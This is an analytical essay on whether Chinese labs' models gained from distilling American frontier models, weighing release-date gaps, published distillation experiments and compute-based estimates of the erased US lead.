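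Even the release date can be uncertain. Hindustan Times dates GLM-5.2 to 13 June, CAISI to 16 June and Interconnects to 22 June. A nine-day difference hardly affects a lag of six months, but it matters for judging whether a follower had time to learn from a particular model.

### From a teacher's launch to a student's release

To learn from a new frontier model, a follower has to get access, send prompts, filter the replies, train on them and test the result before releasing it. Collection can begin almost immediately. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Gathering a large set of answers takes longer. Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba covered 45 days of exchanges, although it later counted 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek in only 14 days.

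Filtering time probably depends on whether a program can check the answers. Training usually takes longer, perhaps three months for a new model by Epoch AI's estimate, but a lab that reuses an existing base model can be faster. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. It said the base model was the same and every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Two months is only a rough guide to how long the post-training took, since Zhipu could have started it before releasing GLM-5.2.

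For example, a lab might spend two weeks collecting answers, one week filtering them, four weeks on post-training and one week testing. It could then release a student eight weeks after the teacher's launch. If it spent three months training a new model instead of four weeks on post-training, the total would be about four months. Some steps can overlap, which would shorten both estimates. MiniMax, for instance, was still querying Claude while it trained the model it was about to release.

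### Five pairs of releases

The dates below come from Epoch AI, AISI, Interconnects, scaling01, and Tveit Ihle and colleagues' post and its comments.

| Frontier model | Released | Follower's model | Released | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Zhipu GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 10 days at most |
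| OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 day |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 37 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 7 days |

A very short gap between a frontier model's release and a follower's is evidence that the follower didn't rely on that frontier model. DeepSeek couldn't have trained V4 Pro on the public version of GPT-5.5 Pro in a day, and K3's core training must have been over before GPT-5.6 Sol came out. The same is almost certainly true of GLM-5 and Opus 4.6. But each follower could still have learned a great deal from older models by the same American companies.

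The White House claims that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to make K3, but K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5. Moonshot had even less time to collect Fable's answers. Hindustan Times reports that on 12 June the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched off access for everyone. Moonshot might have fine-tuned K3 on Fable's answers late in development, but those answers are unlikely to account for much of K3's capability. Older Claude models are more plausible sources because they had been available for longer.

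DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview came out. That was plenty of time to collect o1-preview's answers, but DeepSeek also had time to develop its own method after seeing that OpenAI's worked, so the gap is consistent with both distillation and innovation. The full version of o1 came out only 46 days before R1, so if DeepSeek did use a teacher, o1-preview is more plausible than o1.

Followers' releases would also often come soon after a frontier launch by chance. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at intervals of 35, 12 and 30 days. A follower's model released on a random date between the first and last of these launches would, on average, come out about 15 days after the launch before it.

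### Other explanations for the timing

Competition can bring release dates together without any distillation. A lab may rush out a model in response to a rival's, or choose a day when customers are looking for alternatives. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 the day after the ban on Fable 5. That may have been a coincidence, but it was a very good date for attracting Anthropic's customers. If rivalry sets the dates, releases should cluster whether or not the follower had time to train on the other model's answers.

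Labs that get new chips at about the same time may also finish larger models at about the same time. Better hardware should improve a follower's model across many skills, including skills at which the suspected teacher is weak. Better hardware can't easily explain why GLM-5.3 improved within two months on the same base model, though more chips for post-training could have helped. Zhipu credits the improvement to more varied training environments and more computing power. Lambert notes that a lab can't simply distil those environments, but he has heard that American data companies increasingly sell to Chinese labs. A follower that buys the same environments as a frontier lab could improve at the same skills without any distillation.

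Other labs also learn from a frontier launch which goals are within reach. Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ 77 days after o1-preview, and R1 followed 53 days later. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Labs may have responded faster to o1-preview because they distilled it, or because reasoning was easier to reproduce, since they could add it to base models they already had.

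A change in a follower's rate of progress might be more informative than a single date. scaling01 found that leading Chinese labs began gaining faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025, and considered whether this marked the start of large-scale distillation. scaling01 puts little weight on that idea, because catching up may be easier than leading and labs can practise for the tasks in the index. The ECI trend lines show no sign that China will catch up. Distillation for coding and agent tasks could produce a faster rise on the Artificial Analysis index alone, but so could practising for those tasks.

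### Gains in the new teacher's skills

The most useful pattern to look for is above-trend improvement only in skills that a newly available teacher has and older models lack. Suppose a new Claude model is much better than its predecessors at repairing spreadsheets but no better at chemistry. A follower has been gaining two points a month in both. Three months later, its next model has gained 15 points on spreadsheets and 6 on chemistry, so the spreadsheet gain is 9 points above trend. Distillation could produce this pattern, but so could competition if customers now expect AI models to repair spreadsheets. Comparing the follower with a second lab that has the same trend and commercial motive, but no access to Claude's answers, would help separate the two explanations. If that lab gained 12 points on spreadsheets, only 3 of the follower's 15 points could be attributed to distillation.

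Kimi K3's strengths are uneven in a way that might fit distillation. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the cyber results as support for the distillation allegations. They could be, since American providers block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model distilled from theirs would see fewer examples. The unevenness may also reflect Moonshot putting more of its own effort into coding.

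GLM-5.2 has the opposite profile, though Anthropic also accuses Zhipu of distillation. CAISI found it comparable to a December 2025 model overall and to a February 2026 model on cybersecurity. A weak cybersecurity score is therefore not a reliable sign that a lab distilled.

The timing of GLM-5.3 fits dependence better. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu date from June and July and included grading answers to cybersecurity problems. They were probably too late to shape GLM-5.2 but early enough to shape GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August as substantially better at finding software vulnerabilities and analysing exploits. But Zhipu attributes the improvements to more environments and more computing power, which would produce the same sequence. Epoch AI still found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, a gap no smaller than the one AISI found for GLM-5.2, although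 the two organisations used different tests.

MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model offers a better test of dependence. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare MiniMax's requests before and after the switch. If MiniMax's model improved mainly at tasks it had sent to the new Claude model, and the new Claude model was clearly better at those tasks than its predecessor, then competition or new chips would be a poor explanation. Anthropic's February post reports the size and speed of the switch but doesn't compare the switch with the skills of the model MiniMax released.

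## What training experiments say distillation adds

Researchers who control a model's training can measure the effect of distillation directly. They train copies of one student model on different data and give every copy the same test, so a large difference in scores probably comes from the data. Most published experiments use small students and open teachers, especially DeepSeek's R1, because R1 shows its full reasoning and anyone can run it.

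### From copied answers to copied reasoning

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early study, reported that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style more than its ability.

Students learned much more once they could train on a teacher's reasoning traces as well as its answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the 14-billion-parameter one solved 69.7%. DeepSeek also found that students of a strong teacher consistently beat models trained on human-written data. That weakens the argument that followers could replace frontier outputs with paid experts' work, although experts hired to write down every step might produce better examples than existing human-written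 data.

Hindustan Times gives a similar result as evidence of what Chinese labs can gain from distillation. A small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The article attributes the result to a July 2026 study in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, but doesn't name the study, the small model or the test. The number of examples matches DeepSeek's R1 experiments. But the 31-point rise is measured only against the same model before training. A lab that couldn't distil would have trained its model some other way, and might have gained many of those points anyway.

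Reasoning traces don't guarantee a large gain either. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (Baral, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's reasoning, which raised its score on a mathematics competition from 64.7% to 69.4%. R1 scored 91.4%, so the student closed less than a fifth of the gap. Its answers averaged 220 words, which suggests that it hadn't learned to reason at length as R1 does. When the researchers made it answer in about 31 words, its accuracy fell to 41.9%.

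### Distillation and reinforcement learning from the same start

A fairer way to measure what distillation adds is to compare it with what the lab could have done instead. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek's distilled small models did better than small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, made a similar comparison using a single base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They had R1 answer all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, once each, and fine-tuned the base model on the answers. They compared the result with three models that other teams had trained from the same base using only reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. The table shows the average percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. For reinforcement learning, it shows only the best of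 the three models on each test.

| Test | Base model | Best with reinforcement learning only | With 920 answers from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| HMMT 2025, a harder mathematics competition | 1.9 | 20.9 | 34.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 34.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.1 | 90.7 | 93.8 |

Distillation raised the base model's AIME 2024 score by 44 points, but reinforcement learning alone raised it by 34. For a lab that could have run the reinforcement learning itself, distillation therefore added about 11 points, a quarter of the apparent gain. On the science questions, it added about 2 points of a 25-point gain.

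The 11-point gap depends on how good the alternative to distillation is. The three models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 27% and 51% on AIME 2024, so a different method could have narrowed or widened the gap. The comparison also leaves out the cost of R1's own reinforcement learning, which is reasonable when estimating a follower's gain because the follower doesn't pay for its teacher's training.

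Anthropic's February count for DeepSeek was more than 160 times the size of this set, but DeepSeek did not necessarily gain as much as Hu and colleagues' student model did. The student was a base model with no reasoning training. DeepSeek had had its own reasoning model for a year, so it should gain much less from another thousand traces.

### New ability or more reliable ability

A model can't learn much mathematics from 920 solutions, and Hu and colleagues left in about 130 that had wrong answers. The student probably learned mainly to try an approach, reconsider it and try another. It began to use words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as often as R1 does. The change went beyond style, because blocking those words lowered the student's performance, though it remained comparable.

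The student also wrote much longer answers, averaging about 14,000 tokens on AIME 2024 problems compared with 1,100 for the base model. Some of the improvement therefore comes from using more computation on every question, which the lab pays for each time someone uses the model.

If distillation mostly helps a model apply what it already knows, reinforcement learning on the model itself could produce much of the same improvement, and a follower could manage without the teacher. Researchers can test this by giving the student many attempts at each problem before distillation. If it solves a problem even once in 48 attempts, it could already solve that problem before distillation, though not reliably.

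*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) applies this check to on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's feedback guides its training. Distillation raised every student's average score on a single attempt. But that score never exceeded, on any of the three mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems the same student had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. That fits the idea that distillation makes existing ability more reliable. However, when compared over equal numbers of attempts, a 4-billion-parameter student did clearly better after distillation than before on the hardest benchmark.

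Hu and colleagues' results point further towards distillation adding new ability. On HMMT, their distilled student solved 34.6% of problems in one attempt, while the base model solved 10% in eight. Eight attempts are a much weaker test than 48, though, so the base model might have solved some of the other problems with more attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) may explain the mixed results. The study grouped questions by how often a base model solved them in 256 attempts. A student that had gained new knowledge from its teacher improved on questions of every difficulty, including the hardest. One that had gained only reasoning patterns improved mostly on questions the base model already solved fairly often, and did worse on some of the hardest. Reinforcement learning had the same limitation. A follower could therefore use its own reinforcement learning to replace distilled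 reasoning patterns more easily than distilled knowledge.

### Diminishing returns to more data

Published training sets suggest that exchanges don't all help a student model equally, so the number of exchanges may be a poor guide to the effect of distillation. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists sets ranging from 1,000 questions with reasoning traces to 3.2 million solutions. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the smallest set beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. But the projects used different students, so their scores don't isolate the effect of training-set size.

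*HEAL* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, with one 14-billion-parameter student. The baseline method samples many solutions to each problem and keeps only the good ones. Raising the sampling budget from 30 to 128 increased the student's average score from 49.3% to 50.8%. If a lab did this through an API, the provider would see more than four times as many exchanges for that gain. With the study's own method of building the training data, the student averaged 58.9%, so a better method helped far more than a larger sampling budget.

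Other experiments suggest that the number of traces matters less than how the student is trained. In *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on 131,000 traces, including the teacher's failed attempts as well as its successes, matched a DeepSeek student of the same size trained on 800,000. The choice of teacher also matters. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) reports that students of Alibaba's QwQ-32B consistently beat students of R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

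To illustrate diminishing returns, suppose every tenfold increase in examples adds 5 points to a test score. Doubling the examples would then add only 1.5 points, and losing 90% of them would lower the score by only 5. Anthropic's count of DeepSeek's exchanges rose about 80-fold between its February and September disclosures, which would add nearly 10 points if every exchange became an example. Alibaba's September count was about 12 times DeepSeek's, which would add another 5 or 6 points.

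This curve applies to one skill. A lab that has gained most of what it can from Claude's algebra answers may still gain a great deal from its first thousand examples of spreadsheet work. If Alibaba spread its 151 million exchanges over 1,000 skills, it would have about 151,000 for each. A large total can reflect either heavy repetition in a few subjects or useful amounts of data in many. A provider could help distinguish these by publishing how many distinct tasks the exchanges covered.

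### OpenAI's study of hidden reasoning

OpenAI ran an internal study of how cybersecurity skills pass from one model to another. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what customers normally see (final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions), and the other learned from OpenAI's exact, hidden reasoning traces.

The teacher was an Astra-class model working on programming and defensive security tasks, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). OpenAI tested the students after fine-tuning and again after light reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages from the tests that gave the students the most computation for reasoning.

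| Test | Stage of training | Student with summaries | Student with exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

After reinforcement learning, the student trained on exact traces scored 8 to 10 points higher than the student trained on summaries. OKdiario reports that this advantage appeared only at the largest amount of computation OpenAI tested, and that the student trained on summaries did better with less. Perhaps the student trained on exact traces had learned to reason at a length that helps only when it has enough computation to finish.

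Both students learned from OpenAI's model, so the scores show how much hidden reasoning adds to visible outputs, not how much distillation adds over training without an outside teacher. They suggest that a lab limited to visible outputs can still learn a good deal. But nobody outside OpenAI has replicated the study, and the company has an interest in the result because it used the findings to argue for protecting its reasoning traces. OpenAI plans to repeat the work with other students and training methods.

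### What a better start is worth

Sceptics argue that distillation gives a model a starting point, but that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. In Interconnects, Lambert accepts that distillation can still bring "massive performance boosts" in some skills, particularly when a lab lacks its own full training pipeline.

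OpenAI's scores give the sceptics some support. On SEC-bench Pro, light reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained with summaries by 29 points, while exact traces had given the other student an advantage of only 12 points. On ExploitBench, the gain from reinforcement learning was also about twice the advantage from exact traces. But these gains may have depended on what the student had already learned from the teacher's visible outputs. OpenAI's published comparison can't rule this out, because it includes no student that started reinforcement learning without first training on those outputs.

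The usual reply is that a better start makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Hindustan Times compares the follower's model to a tutored pupil because it benefits from what the American model learned through expensive trial and error. OpenAI's results on how long this head start lasts are mixed. During reinforcement learning, the advantage from exact traces shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro, so the gains from distillation and reinforcement learning overlapped. The advantage grew from 6.4 points to 9.8 on ExploitBench, where the two methods reinforced each other.

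Hu and colleagues report that, with eight attempts at each HMMT problem, the base model solved 10% of the problems at least once and the distilled student solved 65%. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, so the student could learn from up to roughly 6.5 times as many problems of that difficulty.

But the student's attempts are much longer, averaging about 16,600 tokens on HMMT, compared with just under 1,000 for the base model. At least at the beginning, the student would have to write about 20 million tokens to find 100 useful problems (ones it could solve at least once), despite its better start, compared with about 8 million for the base model.

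The saving more likely comes from skipping the early stages of training. The two best models trained only with reinforcement learning also wrote 11,000 to 12,000 tokens per HMMT problem by the end of training, but solved fewer problems than the distilled student. Models like these typically need thousands of training steps. A lab without a teacher could save some of that effort by starting with easier problems or by training its model to imitate the model's own successful attempts.

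Sceptics are probably right that a lab can't get most of its final capability from imitation alone, but a better start might still raise the level its model eventually reaches. An experiment could settle this by continuing reinforcement learning from both starting points until neither model improved. If their final scores matched, distillation would have saved only time and computation. OpenAI did too little reinforcement learning to show whether they would.

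### Why a larger student may gain less

Hu and colleagues' student model has 32 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, nearly 90 times as many. The gain from distillation could be very different in a model that large.

A small student has more room to improve than a large one. In *Beyond Scaling Law*, training on R1's answers raised one student's score by 39.6 points on AIME 2024, from 17.5%, but by only 12.2 points on MATH-500, from 81%. A follower's largest model starts much closer to its teacher on most tests, so it would probably gain fewer points. Those points might still reduce its lag a great deal if they came on the difficult tasks where it trails the frontier.

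Reinforcement learning may also work better in large models. It worked for the 671-billion-parameter R1-Zero, but DeepSeek found distillation more effective for small models. Distillation's 11-point advantage over reinforcement learning in a 32-billion-parameter model might therefore shrink in a model the size of K3.

Other evidence suggests that experiments with small students understate what distillation adds. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) finds that small models learn more from short, simple reasoning than from a strong teacher's long traces. A larger student might be able to use all of a frontier model's reasoning. Most of these experiments also cover mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is a good substitute for a teacher. Distillation could add more for skills that a program can't check, whatever the student's size.

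In one published comparison, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2.5, which is several times the size of Hu and colleagues' student, either on short reasoning examples or on data derived from R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes significant improvements in coding and mathematics from the R1 data, along with much longer answers. Distillation can therefore still help a large model, but the teacher here was DeepSeek's own. A follower that already has a good reasoning model can get some of the same benefit without a frontier lab's outputs.

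## Estimating the erased lead from compute

Analysts usually start from computing power to estimate how far behind a lab like DeepSeek would be without frontier outputs. Release dates show only how far behind a follower actually is, and training experiments show only what a small student gains from a teacher. Compute helps because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, so a follower's compute suggests how good its models ought to be. If they are better than that, distillation may be part of the reason.

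### One model's residual

For a single model, the calculation starts with the number of arithmetic operations in its training:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

*N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter for each token.

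DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and, by DeepSeek's account, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}$$

Epoch AI estimates that training R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the short formula comes close. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would overstate V3's compute 18-fold.

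The analyst then predicts a score from the model's compute and its release date, which matters because methods improve and the same number of operations produces a better model in 2026 than in 2024. Suppose the trend among models released around the same time as the follower's predicts a score of 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for a model with its compute, and every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 12 points. If the follower's model scores 136, its residual is 6 points, the same gain it would get from 3.2 times as much compute (10^(6/12)). If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the frontier gains about 14 points a year, so 6 points equals about five months of frontier progress.

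If some of the models used to fit the trend were also trained by distillation, the prediction already includes part of distillation's effect, and the residual understates that effect. Fitting the trend only to frontier labs' own models avoids most of this problem.

Sanderson and colleagues compared chip hours and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 took 11 times as much computing as DeepSeek's V3, which came out five months later. If methods become three times as efficient each year, ordinary progress over five months explains a factor of 1.6. Assuming the two models are equally capable, this leaves a real residual of roughly 7. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama 3.1 is not, so DeepSeek's design could account for much of that residual without any distillation.

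The method is much less precise when a lab discloses less. Someone who knew only that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters would have to guess how many it uses per token and how much text it trained on. If K3 uses 2% of its parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If it uses 5.5%, as V3 does, and trained on 40 trillion tokens, its training took 3.7 × 10²⁵. At 15-fold growth a year, the gap between these guesses equals 7.6 months of frontier progress, which is more than most estimates of the whole effect of distillation.

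### What ends up in the residual

The residual includes anything that makes a model better than its counted compute and its date predict. That covers distillation and any of the lab's own innovations that are better than the methods in general use. An innovation that every lab has adopted is already part of the trend.

Reinforcement learning can also inflate the residual, because 6*ND counts only pretraining compute and leaves out the millions of attempts the model makes later. If a follower used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, its true total would be twice the estimate. At 15-fold growth a year, that doubling takes 3.1 months, which an analyst might wrongly credit to distillation. The error is smaller if the analyst has also left out reinforcement learning for the models that set the trend. The residual could even be too small in that case, since American firms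 now use more than half of their compute for such techniques.

A distiller also benefits from computation outside its own budget, because the provider's chips generate the answers. This computation is small compared with a training run. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter used. If a lab collects 400 billion tokens from a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each one, the provider spends 8 × 10²² operations, about 2% of what DeepSeek spent training V3. The distiller benefits more from the computation used to train the teacher. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that distillers free-ride on the expensive reinforcement learning behind American models.

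Training a model for benchmarks raises its scores without raising its general ability, so it enlarges the residual too. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report and eight months behind on CAISI's. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so the choice of tests alone changes its residual by about six months.

Scores also have a margin of error. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2 an ECI score of 144.6, with a range of 141.0 to 147.2. At 14 points a year, that range covers about five months of frontier progress. A residual of a few months for one model could therefore be noise.

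### From a compute ratio to months

Most public estimates avoid these difficulties with single models by comparing whole labs or countries. Suppose a frontier lab has *R* times as much compute as a follower, and the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. If both use equally good methods, the follower today is where the frontier was when its effective compute was *R* times smaller. That was *t* years ago, where *g*ᵗ = *R*. Solving for *t* and converting it to months gives

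$$\text{counterfactual lag}=12\times\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

At 15-fold growth a year, a tenfold compute gap implies a lag of 12 × ln(10)/ln(15), or 10.2 months. Subtracting the observed lag from this figure gives the erased lead. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of the gap adds about three months at this growth rate.

The formula gives the backward-looking gap that scaling01 describes. The forward-looking gap depends on the follower's own growth. If the follower is 16 times behind and its effective compute grows only eightfold a year, it needs 16 months to reach the frontier's present level, even though the frontier was at the follower's level 12.3 months ago.

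Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek's R1, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. If compute grows 15-fold a year, R1 should have trailed o1 by 10.2 months. DeepSeek released it only 4.3 months after o1-preview, which leaves 5.9 months of the expected lag to explain. If o1 took half as much compute as Epoch AI guessed, the unexplained part falls to 2.8 months.

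We could infer little about distillation from even the larger of those figures, because the assumption of equal methods is false here. Epoch AI notes that learning to train reasoning models improved efficiency far more than most innovations do. DeepSeek adopted that method within months of o1-preview, when few other labs had it, and would have gained from it whether or not it copied any of OpenAI's outputs.

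The assumption matters just as much for whole labs. At 15-fold growth, if a follower's methods were twice as efficient as the frontier's, a 16-fold gap in compute would be an eightfold gap in effective compute, and the counterfactual lag would be 9.2 months. If its methods were half as efficient, the gap would be 32-fold and the lag 15.4 months.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The most widely repeated estimate comes from IFP, and ChinaTalk relays its main steps. IFP compared the compute available to the top American and Chinese labs, including chips that the Chinese labs rent abroad, and found that the American labs had roughly 16 times as much. It used the historical relationship between compute and capability to convert that ratio into an expected lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation erases about 6.5 months of that lead, using evidence such as DeepSeek's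 experiments with models distilled from R1.

Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China*, an article on a financial news site, that IFP measured capability with the ECI. Heffernan says the 16-fold advantage is in training compute, while ChinaTalk refers to AI compute in general. The two measures can differ because a lab also uses its chips to serve customers and run experiments, and may devote a larger share of them to training than its rivals do.

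80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation in IFP's estimate to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison holds because the expected lag is proportional to the logarithm of the gap. Four times as many chips would shrink a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one, and ln 4 is half of ln 16, so the expected lag would also halve.

IFP's three figures fit together neatly. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, which is also the current lag according to 80,000 Hours. This agreement supports IFP's estimate if IFP worked out distillation's effect from the R1 experiments alone, but not if it adjusted that effect until the total matched the observed lag. ChinaTalk's summary is compatible with either method. The R1 experiments are also a weak guide to the largest Chinese models, because the experiments used small student models and DeepSeek's own model as the teacher.

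If distillation accounts for all 6.5 months, as the close fit implies, then cheaper datasets, copied methods and the labs' own innovations together added nothing, or some disadvantage cancelled them out. According to ChinaTalk, cheaper datasets and copied methods did help. In its summary, ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow at all.

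Fist, Khan and colleagues had published different figures for IFP in August 2026. They gave the United States roughly a tenfold advantage in compute, citing forthcoming work, and said this enabled a capability lead of about eight months. They added that countering distillation could extend the lead by about seven months, citing an estimate from American industry. The companies that could have supplied such an estimate have a commercial interest in it.

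The August figures imply a *g* of about 32 if a tenfold compute advantage alone produces an eight-month lead. In that case, compute fully explains the observed lag, and distillation has erased none of the lead. If the lead would have been 15 months without distillation, *g* is only about 6. IFP's later estimate, with 16 times the compute and a 13-month lead, implies a *g* of about 13. These rates of progress differ too much to describe the same frontier.

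Saif Khan has also given an estimate under his own name. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, researchers put Chinese models three to six months behind, and Khan thinks the gap "could almost double" without distillation. Distillation would then have erased a little under three to six months of the American lead.

Khan's estimate may not be independent of IFP's. Hindustan Times places him at the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, but he co-authored IFP's August report, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, introduces him as being from IFP. His "almost double" is also very close to IFP's finding that distillation halves the expected gap. Hindustan Times gives no method for the estimate, which adds little support unless he used different data.

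### How fast the frontier moves

The growth factor *g* is the growth in compute multiplied by the improvement in methods. If each year frontier compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient, *g* is 15. The table keeps IFP's figure of a 16-fold compute advantage and the fivefold growth in compute, and varies only the improvement in methods. The results come from the formula above, not from IFP. The last column assumes an observed lag of seven months.

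| Yearly gain in efficiency of methods | *g* | Counterfactual lag | Erased lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 | 12.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 6-fold | 30 | 9.8 months | 2.8 months |
| 16-fold | 80 | 7.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 60-fold | 300 | 5.8 months | −1.2 months |

When the frontier moves quickly, even a large compute advantage is worth only a few months, and little of the lead is missing. A negative figure means that followers did worse than their compute predicted. This could happen even if distillation helped them, because weaker methods or inferior data could have set them back more.

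The efficiency estimates in the table differ partly because they measure different things. Researchers can train small models with an old and a new method and compare the compute each needs to reach the same performance. Such tests usually cover only pretraining, so they miss most of the gains from reinforcement learning since 2024. A *g* based on them is probably too low, which makes the erased lead look too large.

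Researchers can also measure how much less compute a new model needs to match an old score. This captures every kind of improvement, but the result varies widely with the test. Epoch AI compared Alibaba's Qwen models trained on R1's outputs with ordinary models. The distilled models reached the same scores with several times less pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. A single year's improvement could therefore look far larger on mathematics than on science.

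A more serious problem is that these models were also distilled. If distillation is why later models reach old scores with so little compute, an analyst who calculates *g* from their gains counts distillation as ordinary progress. The formula then predicts a short lag even without distillation, and the erased lead disappears from the estimate. To avoid this, *g* should measure how quickly the frontier labs improve with their own methods and without an outside teacher.

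Compute growth is similarly ambiguous, because a lab's largest training run, total stock of chips and yearly spending can all grow at different rates. The ratio *R* and the growth factor *g* need to be based on the same measure. A calculation that takes *R* from total chips and *g* from the largest training runs will be wrong if the labs are changing the share of their chips they use for training.

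The observed lag has averaged seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI tentatively attributes its steadiness to an overall compute gap that hasn't changed much either. This supports the formula, which predicts a steady lag when *R* and *g* are steady. It doesn't show how large the counterfactual lag is, because a compute advantage worth 13 months, with distillation always recovering six, would produce the same observed lag as one worth seven months with no distillation. If the lag was several months longer when followers had less access to frontier outputs but the compute gap was similar, that would suggest distillation later closed part of it.

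### How much compute Chinese labs have

Estimates of the American advantage range from about fivefold to a hundredfold, mainly because they measure different things. The figures in months below are again based on an assumed 15-fold growth in effective compute.

| What the ratio compares | Source | Ratio | Counterfactual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's share of the world's high-end AI compute | Federal Reserve, 2025 | 5.3 | 7.4 months |
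| Compute each country can use | Fist and colleagues | 10 | 10.2 months |
| Compute of the top labs, including rented chips | IFP, relayed by ChinaTalk | 16 | 12.3 months |
| AI computing power each country produces | 80,000 Hours | 50 | 17.3 months |

Just Security cites Federal Reserve figures showing that the United States has 74% of high-end AI compute and China has 14%. On that ratio, compute alone would explain the seven-month lag almost exactly, leaving no erased lead to attribute to distillation. On the production ratio, followers would have erased ten months of the lead.

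This estimate should use the ratio of usable compute, not the ratio of chip production, because Chinese labs train on many chips that China didn't make. Fist and colleagues estimate the American advantage at 50 to 100 times in production but only 10 times in usable compute. Chinese firms narrow the gap with legal purchases, smuggled chips, chips that foreign factories make for front companies, and rented computing time.

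National totals are also misleading, because no single lab can use all of a country's chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that OpenAI has 5–10% of the world's advanced compute, Google about 15% and DeepSeek barely 1%. That gives OpenAI at least 5 to 10 times DeepSeek's compute and Google at least 15 times, though Google doesn't use all of its compute for AI. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The right ratio therefore depends on which two labs an analyst compares, and a figure for the top labs as a group may be inaccurate for Alibaba and even more so for MiniMax.

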